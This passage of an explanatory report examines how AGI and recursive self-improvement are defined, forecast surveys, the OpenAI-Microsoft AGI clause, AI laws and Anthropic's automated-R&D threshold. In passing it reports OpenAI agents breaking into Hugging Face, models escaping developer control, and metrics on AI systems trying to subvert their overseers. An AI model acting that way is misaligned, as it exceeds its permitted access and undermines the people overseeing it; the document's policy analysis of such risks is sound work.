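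*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives one reason why forecasting sites tend to produce early dates. A site needs conditions that someone can check, and these are usually narrower than what people mean by AGI, so a system can meet them sooner. The report also notes that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists forecast its effects. A prediction of AGI by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

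Definitions don't account for all the disagreement, though. The two AI Futures forecasters use the same definition, but their dates are two years apart. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. That question is much more precise than any definition of AGI, but the median answers still differed, at 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

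Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap when they asked American adults and Anthropic's staff the same questions for *The AI expectations gap*, a study published by Anthropic. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The second comparison is less direct because respondents were judging different jobs, so a programmer at Anthropic and a nurse could agree completely about AI and still give different answers.

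Another way to keep the definition fixed is to ask the same question repeatedly over several years. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. If the criteria stayed the same, the drop came from people changing their minds rather than from a new definition.

Under looser definitions, some researchers say AGI already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers and defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Slightly more, 26.2%, said AI capable of recursive self-improvement already exists, under a definition that allows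 some human involvement. The definition probably explains part of the contrast with 2050, but the survey was also small and asked different people five months later.

### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts' surveys allow a better comparison because the project asked both questions in the same survey and chose at random who would see which. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Of these, 1,714 answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and 774 answered one about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions included instructions to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work in which being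 human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

Grace explains in her *FAQ* on the method that the survey showed most questions to between 5% and 50% of respondents. The smaller number of answers about occupations therefore doesn't mean that people skipped the question. Random selection also makes it unlikely that the people who got the occupations question happened to be more sceptical about AI.

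Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. They have done this for both questions in every survey:

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
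| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In 2023, the researchers' answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for automating every occupation until 2116. This order makes little sense. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too. The 50% date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks.

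Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap, which Portfolio reports was still unexplained in the 2024 results. They mention two differences between the questions. One is that only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain most of the gap only if researchers think wars or other disasters are quite likely to hold science back for decades.

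The other difference seems a more promising explanation. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be replaced, and say when that would happen. Thinking about the hardest cases first may have led them to give later dates for all occupations. People who answered the task question had no such reminder. AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking half of the people who get the task question to name the hardest task first.

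People may think of obstacles such as laws, customers and trade unions when they read "occupation", despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues describe the occupations forecast as requiring "economic deployment", which the survey's wording rules out. Language models drafted most of the RAND report, but the researchers who checked it left that description in. Some readers therefore prefer the task date as a purer forecast of ability. That is reasonable if the occupation answers do include such obstacles, but nobody has shown that they do.

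Forecasts also change with the format of the answer. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that half of the people who got the task question gave the years in which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave the chance they expected in 10, 20 and 40 years. For the same definition, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

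AI Impacts' later analysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treats tasks and occupations as two versions of one question. It pools them, changes some of the statistics, and gets a median of 2073. A headline about the 2023 survey could therefore give 2047, 2073 or 2116 without misreporting the data.

The same survey shows how wording can affect forecasts about self-improvement. Respondents read an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median answer was that this argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. Grace and colleagues also asked how likely a dramatic rise in the pace of technological progress was after high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within 30 years. These answers may be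 consistent, since the periods differ and the argument is only that the feedback "could" have this effect. Because of that "could", the first answer is not a forecast of a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion.

### Before you repeat a date

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thinks there is an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that a commercial AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happens, the median expert gives 2050 as the median date. A newspaper that shortened this to "experts expect AGI by 2050" would change the event being forecast, omit the condition and present a median date as a deadline.

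To interpret a forecast, a reader needs to know what would have to happen for it to come true, who would decide that it had, and what probability goes with the date. A median leaves an even chance that the event comes later, and the range around it can be very wide. In August 2025, when the Metaculus median for the harder question was July 2032, the middle half of the forecast ran from November 2027 to December 2041. Someone planning a pension may need a different end of that range from someone planning safety rules.

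In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts also forecast that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. One result doesn't show that their 2050 forecast is too late, because office work involves much more than software, but it is a reason to suspect that these experts underestimate the pace of progress.

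Finally, it matters when people answered a survey, not just when the results came out. AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, two months before Anthropic launched Claude Code. According to Portfolio, only about 10% of those invited responded, and the sample probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to find participants. The 2042 date therefore reflects the views of 1,580 researchers, mostly from outside those companies, before they had seen coding agents do much of the work at an AI laboratory.

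## Where does a definition carry legal or financial force?

Disagreements about what AGI means usually have no practical consequences, but a definition has legal or financial force when a contract ends one company's rights on the day AGI arrives, or when a law or safety policy imposes duties on the developers of a certain kind of AI. Such a definition must specify who applies it as well as what counts.

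### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. According to OpenAI's public description of its structure, Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived, using the charter's definition of systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The board ran a non-profit whose mission was to make AGI benefit everyone, and this restriction let it withhold the most powerful systems from an investor.

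The clause also let OpenAI end much of what Microsoft was paying for. The charter's definition of AGI doesn't list specific jobs or set a passing score, so Microsoft would have had little to cite if it thought the board was wrong.

In 2023 the companies reportedly added a second test, which required OpenAI to have systems capable of earning the maximum profit it owed its early investors. That maximum was about $100 billion, the figure critics of AGI like to cite. WIRED reported in June 2025 that Microsoft had to approve any finding that OpenAI had passed. The test is an odd measure of intelligence because it depends on sales, so even a brilliant system would fail if OpenAI gave it away. It makes more sense as a contract term, because it protected Microsoft from losing the technology before earning its money back.

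WIRED also described an unpublished OpenAI paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which graded AI systems in stages instead of naming a single point where AGI begins. Some people familiar with the paper told the magazine that the Microsoft contract was one reason OpenAI had not released it, since a published scale could make it harder to declare AGI later. OpenAI denied holding the paper back to protect its relationship with Microsoft. This account comes closer than the critics' usual examples to showing that a company kept "AGI" vague for money, but its sources are unnamed.

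In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the same deal valued Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion.

The panel's decision still had financial and legal consequences. According to Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, although it would make the payments over a longer period. The terms that Willison reproduces gave Microsoft the right to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. If the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2028, Microsoft would have lost that right two years early.

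Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models had to stay within limits on computing power. The companies could measure those limits, but they announced no comparable test for the panel to apply to AGI.

In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. On 27 April, they dropped the AGI clause. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030, regardless of how OpenAI's technology develops. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft has stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI.

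| Terms from | Test for AGI | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's charter | OpenAI's board |
| 2023, as reported | Systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI, with Microsoft's approval |
| October 2025 | A definition in the contract | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel |
| April 2026 | None, because fixed dates replaced it | Nobody |

When Brockman suggested in September 2026 that people might look back on Astra as the first AGI, his remark did not change what OpenAI owed Microsoft. Under the 2019 terms, the OpenAI board's opinion on the same question would have determined whether Microsoft could use the model.

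### "General-purpose" is not "general intelligence"

Legislators have mostly avoided this problem by leaving AGI out of their laws. The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models". Article 3 defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can form part of many other systems or applications. As a rough guide, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

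The Act has a stricter category for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose makers must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

"General-purpose" describes the range of things people can use a model for. Someone who reads "general-purpose AI" as "general AI" would wrongly think that European law had recognised dozens of AGIs. The Act's definition doesn't compare the model with a person, require it to learn anything new after release, or set a standard of performance beyond "competently". Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 operations, which meets the law's threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities,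 but GPT-4 scored 27% on the ten-domain AGI Score. The law covers models that could do widespread harm, and a model can be widely used and dangerous while still far from matching a well-educated adult.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, starts from a similar idea. It defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, designed "for generality of output", and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties, such as publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risk, apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

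New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version with a test based on training cost, then amended it to follow California's approach, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million.

| Law | Category | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model | Above 10^23 operations, as a guide |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Above 10^25, as a presumption |
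| California, SB 53 | Frontier model | Above 10^26 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier model | Above 10^26 |

A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's presumption of systemic risk but would not count as a frontier model in California or New York. The classifications differ because the governments set different thresholds for training compute, not because they disagree about how intelligent the model is.

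A developer can calculate computing power before training begins, which gives it a great advantage over the definitions of AGI. But it measures an input to the model rather than the model's abilities. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, then an ability that takes 10^26 operations to produce today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A model trained with that smaller amount would have the same ability but would not count as a frontier model under California's law. Legislators foresaw this, so SB 53 directs a state agency to recommend updates to the definitions, and the AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold.

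These laws don't use recursive self-improvement as a threshold either, but they address some of the dangers people associate with it. SB 53 treats a model escaping its developer's control as a possible source of catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, which would include using them to automate AI research. The EU Act mentions models that copy themselves or train other models in an introductory passage, which guides interpretation but doesn't create duties.

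### Superintelligence in Washington and Beijing

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, and may be able to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. A system that only matched human performance could meet the second condition, although most researchers would call it AGI and reserve "superintelligence" for something far beyond that level. Because the definition also includes self-modification, a system that outperformed every living scientist but couldn't modify itself might not qualify.

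The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to set up a committee to study where advanced AI is heading, including technologies that could lead to AGI. This provision does not give AI companies a duty that begins when AGI arrives.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". These measures depend little on what "super intelligence" means, because any company with risky products could use an auditor and a board committee.

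The United States and China had differed over the same word a few days earlier. After Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to the term. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but in its own statement of 26 September it called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Taken literally, the American name covers only systems that neither country is known to have, while the Chinese name could cover existing technology such as chips, deepfakes or military drones. Neither name is binding, but the difference may affect what each side thinks it has agreed to discuss.

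### How Anthropic defines a doubling

Companies' safety policies contain the most detailed attempts to define AI-driven acceleration. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has a capability threshold for automated research and development. Anthropic can meet it through autonomy, meaning that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or through what the policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

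For acceleration to count as dramatic, Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in its models' overall capabilities. It must also be plausible that this doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", such that progress is likely to accelerate further if the trend continues. The doubling is relative to both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models.

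The test strictly requires progress to double, but its standard of proof is loose. Anthropic can count a doubling it expects but hasn't observed, and automation need only plausibly account for a substantial part of it.

According to a footnote, "double the rate of progress" means two years' worth of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses 3 times as much computing power for training and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient. Together these have the same effect as 9 times the computing power. A second normal year would multiply that by 9 again, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, not 18-fold.

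Anthropic adds that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, and Cotra estimates how large the difference might be. AI can help researchers find better algorithms, but it doesn't by itself give the company more chips. In the footnote's example, if computing power still grows 3-fold, algorithms must provide the other 27-fold gain, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so tripling the pace of discovery through labour alone takes 9 times as much labour (3 × 3). She gives a range of 4 to 9 times, and thinks the figure may now be about 10 because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

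Under the same assumptions, doubling labour productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of only about 1.4. With computing power growing as before, the year's total gain would be about 14-fold, much closer to the normal 9 than to 81. A newspaper could therefore correctly report that AI had "doubled" research at a company that was still far from its own threshold.

### Doubled progress, or doubled by AI?

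Anthropic's test is different from "AI has doubled the pace of progress", as people often shorten it. METR's November estimates for the company show why. METR put the pace of progress at 1.9 times the old rate and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. That share is 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so AI's contribution alone would have brought the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

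One could also compare the current pace with today's pace without AI, which would be 1.18 times the old rate on these figures. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives about 1.6. The table also gives results for a pace of exactly 2, METR's rounder estimate.

| What has to double | If the pace is 1.9 | If the pace is 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The overall pace, compared with the old pace | 1.9, just short | 2.0, doubled |
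| The old pace plus AI's contribution only | 1.72, not doubled | 1.8, not doubled |
| Today's pace, compared with today's pace without AI | 1.61, not doubled | 1.67, not doubled |

If AI is still responsible for 80% of the increase, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 for AI's contribution alone to double the old pace. The last row requires a higher overall pace, about 2.7. Anthropic's wording doesn't make it entirely clear whether the pace it would "expect" without AI means the old trend or the last row's estimate for today. If it means the estimate for today, a company could double its old pace, get most of the gain from AI, and still fall short.

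AI could also double the pace of progress compared with what it would have been without AI, yet leave the overall pace unchanged. This would happen if new ideas became so hard to find that progress would have slowed to half its old pace, and AI restored it. Anthropic considered such a case when it revised the threshold in July and decided that it would not count. If AI only offsets a slowdown, there may be no reason to expect faster progress later. The company said it wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

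OpenAI set a much higher threshold in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Its "critical" level for self-improvement is recursive self-improvement, which the company equates with fully automated AI research. One sign is an AI research scientist that outperforms people. The other is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At METR's estimate of 1.9, Anthropic would need a little over half the time it used to for the same progress. A company could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold while still well short of OpenAI's. OpenAI's second sign also measures speed, although its definition concerns whether people are still needed.

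### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

Anthropic's earlier verdicts on automated research were negative. In February 2026 it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, automating research. METR (2026) agreed in May, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original case alone. Besides objecting to the weak staff survey, METR said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation and had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that the conclusion did not extend to Mythos Preview, a stronger model.

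By August Anthropic was much closer to the threshold, at 1.97 times the old pace by METR's calculation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, lean towards thinking that the models had not. The measurement is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean much, but people are likely to argue about it when a policy sets its threshold at 2.

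Cotra went further on 6 November. She wrote that, from her reading of METR's main study and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration "has already been crossed", though she gave this as her own opinion, not METR's. Her view fits a pace ratio of about 2 and a test that needs only a plausible case for automation. One weakness is that METR compared the past year with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy also requires twice the *fastest* pace sustained without much help from AI. If progress was unusually quick during part of the earlier period, measuring against that part would give a lower ratio.

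Anthropic changed its position that month, in documents for its planned share sale. On 2 November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a statement on 5 November, reproduced by ETV Bharat, its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report covering where the company stood against its policy. Anthropic amended its prospectus on 10 November, before that report had appeared. According to Zinner, the company had now determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and the models it expected to build rather than the performance of its existing models.

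In the technical report for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest public model, dated one day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two judgments don't conflict, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is going. But someone who quoted only one of them could use an Anthropic document to support the claim that the company had crossed its line, or that it hadn't.

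A good reason to let expectations count is that test scores show how fast research was going when a company developed the models, and the pace may have changed by the time the scores are in. Zinner reports that Anthropic acknowledged to investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than scores. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and its redactions from METR's study include forecasts for future models.

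### What follows from crossing it?

Under an earlier version of the policy, reaching a threshold would have stopped training unless Anthropic could be certain the AI would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this automatic trigger in February 2026, partly because an executive saw little sense in stopping alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

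Crossing the threshold now triggers several projects. Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep detailed logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems check them for threats, test Claude's behavior systematically, and publish its progress for outside experts to review. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including protection against theft by the most capable states, but Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own.

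Anthropic promises to delay development in some circumstances. If it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if all of its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. The threshold for automated research is supposed to mark when a model is "highly capable", so meeting it matters for these promises, but whether Anthropic has to wait can also depend on a competitor's progress. In the November filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications".

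Because the policy is voluntary, a regulator can't fine Anthropic just for misapplying its own definition. The company handles its duties under laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. But American securities law lets investors sue over materially false or misleading statements in the documents a company files to sell its shares, including its prospectus. Anthropic wrote its definition of dramatic acceleration as a safety measure, but it now has to be careful what it tells shareholders about that definition.

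## What evidence would policy need for each claim?

People still disagree about what AGI and recursive self-improvement mean, but governments can often make AI policy without a settled definition, because most policies depend on a narrower claim that someone can check. For instance, retraining programmes make sense if AI is putting people out of work, whether or not AI can improve itself.

The table lists five separate claims and the evidence that bears on each. The third column lists evidence that people often cite for a claim but that does little to support it.

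| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Evidence often cited that doesn't | Policies it could justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises workers' output | Trials that compare people's finished work with and without AI; records of output per hour | Test scores; the share of code AI writes; workers' guesses about time saved | Training; use of AI in public services; help for people who lose their jobs, if employment records show losses |
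| AI has a specific dangerous ability | Tests of that ability before release; trials of how much AI helps a beginner do something harmful; incidents | High marks in exams; the company's opinion on whether the model is AGI | Limits on who can use the model; protection against theft; compulsory testing and incident reports |
| AI speeds up AI research | The pace of progress before and after researchers adopted AI, with figures for spending, staff and chips | Lines of code; staff surveys; one model's jump in test scores | Compulsory reporting; outside auditors; more frequent government reviews |
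| AI matches people across the board | Results on a wide range of tasks chosen in advance, including long projects, memory and reliability | A perfect score on one test; a humanlike conversation; an executive's announcement | Plans for much wider job losses; changes to taxes and income support |
| The loop has become self-sustaining | Returns to research effort; measurements of bottlenecks; progress that keeps accelerating without more people or chips | The share of code AI writes; a single doubling in pace; AI's help in building one model | Limits on automated AI research; emergency powers; an international pause |

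The last column lists what the evidence could justify, because evidence alone never determines policy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast but disagree about what to do because they weigh security against innovation differently.

A government needs stronger evidence for a claim when the policy based on it would do more harm if the claim were false. If a government makes AI companies report how much of their research is done by AI, and the research turns out not to be speeding up, the companies have wasted some staff time. If governments halt AI development because of a false claim, patients may wait years longer for treatments that AI would have helped to find.

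Sarma and colleagues think policies on jobs can respond to measurable effects, such as layoffs and falling wages. They think governments should still prepare the funding and retraining programmes in advance, because these take years to set up. Safety policies can't wait for widespread use, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Governments therefore need access to such a model before the company releases it.

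### Why the share of code can't justify a pause

Suppose governments are negotiating an international pause in the development of more capable AI. One delegate supports it because she fears that each round of AI improvement will make the next one faster, until people lose control of the process. As evidence, she cites a leading company where AI writes 80% of the code. The figure may well be correct, but AI could write all the code at a company whether its progress was about to accelerate out of control or its researchers were running out of ideas. She needs evidence that would look different depending on whether the process she fears was about to happen.

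Estimates of the returns to research effort would help her more. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call these returns r. This corresponds to λ/β in the growth model described earlier, so once AI does all AI research, progress fades if r is below 1 and accelerates as long as r stays above 1.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation. But the corresponding estimate by Cunningham and colleagues was about 1, which is the dividing line. Both estimates rest on limited data, so the delegate and her opponent could each cite a different one.

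She would also need to know whether anything else, such as limited computing power for experiments, is likely to hold progress back. If researchers need ever larger experiments as models grow, the available data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion, which Chan and colleagues define as AI compressing years of progress into months or less. If small experiments can predict what will work in large models, computing power may not be much of an obstacle. Chan and colleagues say nobody has enough data to decide between these possibilities.

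A single training run can also take three months or more, though companies can keep improving a model they have already trained. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own attempts instead, but that may not work in fields like biology, where checking an answer can require a slow and expensive experiment. There is almost no evidence on which research tasks will be hardest to automate.

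Most of the missing data is inside AI companies. To estimate r properly, researchers need to know how a company divides its research budget between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures. They say existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or don't specify what to report. The paper's 22 authors include Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, whose employers would have to comply, so at least some people in the industry think the idea is workable.

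In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems try to subvert the people overseeing them. Because some of the figures would be commercially sensitive, they suggest that governments collect them confidentially and perhaps combine them across the industry. They warn against relying on any single metric. For example, letting AI make more of a company's important research decisions might be fine by itself, but would be alarming if reviewers were also finding more defects in AI's work.

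Even excellent estimates wouldn't be enough to justify a pause. They could show that progress was likely to run away, but the delegate would also have to argue that the resulting systems would be dangerous, that a pause would make them safer and that countries could check whether others were complying. Forecasters are also less certain than the r estimates might suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that six years of AI progress would happen in two. They put the chance at 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. A supporter and an opponent of the pause could both accept that figure but disagree about how much risk to take. The supporter could say that 18% is far too high if the result might be a catastrophe, and the opponent could say that a pause would probably be unnecessary.

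Governments that wait for precise estimates, though, may get them only after the loop has started. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. A legislature could require companies to report their data now and begin work on the terms of a possible pause, without yet agreeing to one. The share of code that AI writes is a good reason to require reporting, because it suggests that something important may be happening inside these companies, and the government needs better data to find out what.

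### Advice that depends on a definition

RAND has run exercises in which people practise responding to a crisis involving AGI. According to RAND's Rich Girven, it held 52 of them in about a year, using nine scenarios. Each lasted two hours, and the participants included policymakers, researchers and people from industry.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario in which participants advise the US president. They first learn that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company asks for government support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it says represents AGI.

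The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the United States had to respond, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a decisive advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. The advice also depended on what participants feared most. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to slow China down or speed up American companies, while those most worried about AI's threat to humanity were more willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

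An adviser's definition of AGI could change how urgently they want the government to act. Suppose one adviser takes AGI to mean a system that matches a well-educated adult. She may imagine China gaining millions of extra office workers, which would matter a great deal but would take time to change the balance of power. Another adviser takes it to mean a system that can do AI research without people. He may imagine China's lead growing every week and want the president to act the same day.

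Sarma and colleagues, also at RAND, later wrote that recommendations in RAND's exercises "varied dramatically" with the definition and the time available. Predd and colleagues describe the result more cautiously. The exercises can't show that the definitions caused the differences, because participants brought their own. Someone who already favoured an aggressive response may have preferred a definition that made it seem urgent. RAND could test this by giving randomly assigned groups different definitions but otherwise identical briefings.

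The participants also had to decide whether to believe the technical claims. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. An adviser could investigate that without defining AGI, by asking what the company's system can do and how long China would need to build a similar one.

### Dangerous abilities may come first

A second report titled *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes another series of RAND exercises, with ten runs and 119 participants. The crisis begins when someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, causing a pandemic. Doctors would have to treat the same patients whether the AI was an AGI or a narrow program good only at biology.

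Sarma and colleagues argue that dangerous abilities may arrive before AGI "under any definition". A system might be able to break into computer networks, help with biological weapons or manipulate people while still failing at much of what an ordinary adult can do. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did real damage regardless of whether anyone considered them AGI.

The risk of delay is a strong argument against any law that waits for AGI before it imposes safeguards. Chan and colleagues explain why delay could be especially harmful in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make, distribute and administer every dose of a vaccine. A few months' warning could therefore matter far more than it would for a software flaw, which AI might help fix as quickly as it found it.

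*January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes a workshop whose participants thought that definitions based on benchmarks, or standard tests, were a poor guide to strategic risk. They wanted governments to watch for systems that can automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or affect military outcomes.

A test of a dangerous ability can still mislead. A model might write accurate toxin-making instructions that a beginner could not follow without a laboratory and years of practice. Sarma and colleagues say governments should therefore also consider the practical barriers and whether the ability helps attackers more than defenders. A trial in which beginners attempt a harmless version of the task, some with AI and some without, would be better evidence than a written exam. But it would be slower and more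 expensive, and the result might be out of date by the time the next model appeared.

### Sharpen the term

A better definition of "AGI" could reduce confusion about the term. Aguilera Briones, who compared the results of applying rival definitions in June 2026, also proposed a framework for deciding whether a definition is fit for public use. It scores the definition on five criteria and then examines who wrote it, who profits from a particular result, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may change the definition later.

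Aguilera Briones's best argument is that whoever applies a definition that matters may have a stake in the answer. He compares a company's definition of AGI to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which is suspect even if the technical content is sound. The original contract between OpenAI and Microsoft illustrates this well, because it let OpenAI's own board decide whether the company had reached AGI. He is particularly concerned about countries that import AI, and with it the exporter's definitions. He thinks they need institutions that can challenge and revise those definitions.

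The main objection is that a sharper definition won't produce agreement. Aguilera Briones himself compares "intelligence" to words such as "art" and "democracy", whose meanings competent speakers keep disputing because the words express approval as well as describe something. His framework could help a government choose a definition for a particular purpose and explain its choice. But a company that preferred a different definition could keep using it in its advertising, and the public would still hear both. Nobody yet knows whether two officials using the framework separately would reach the same result.

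### Tie it to a set of tasks

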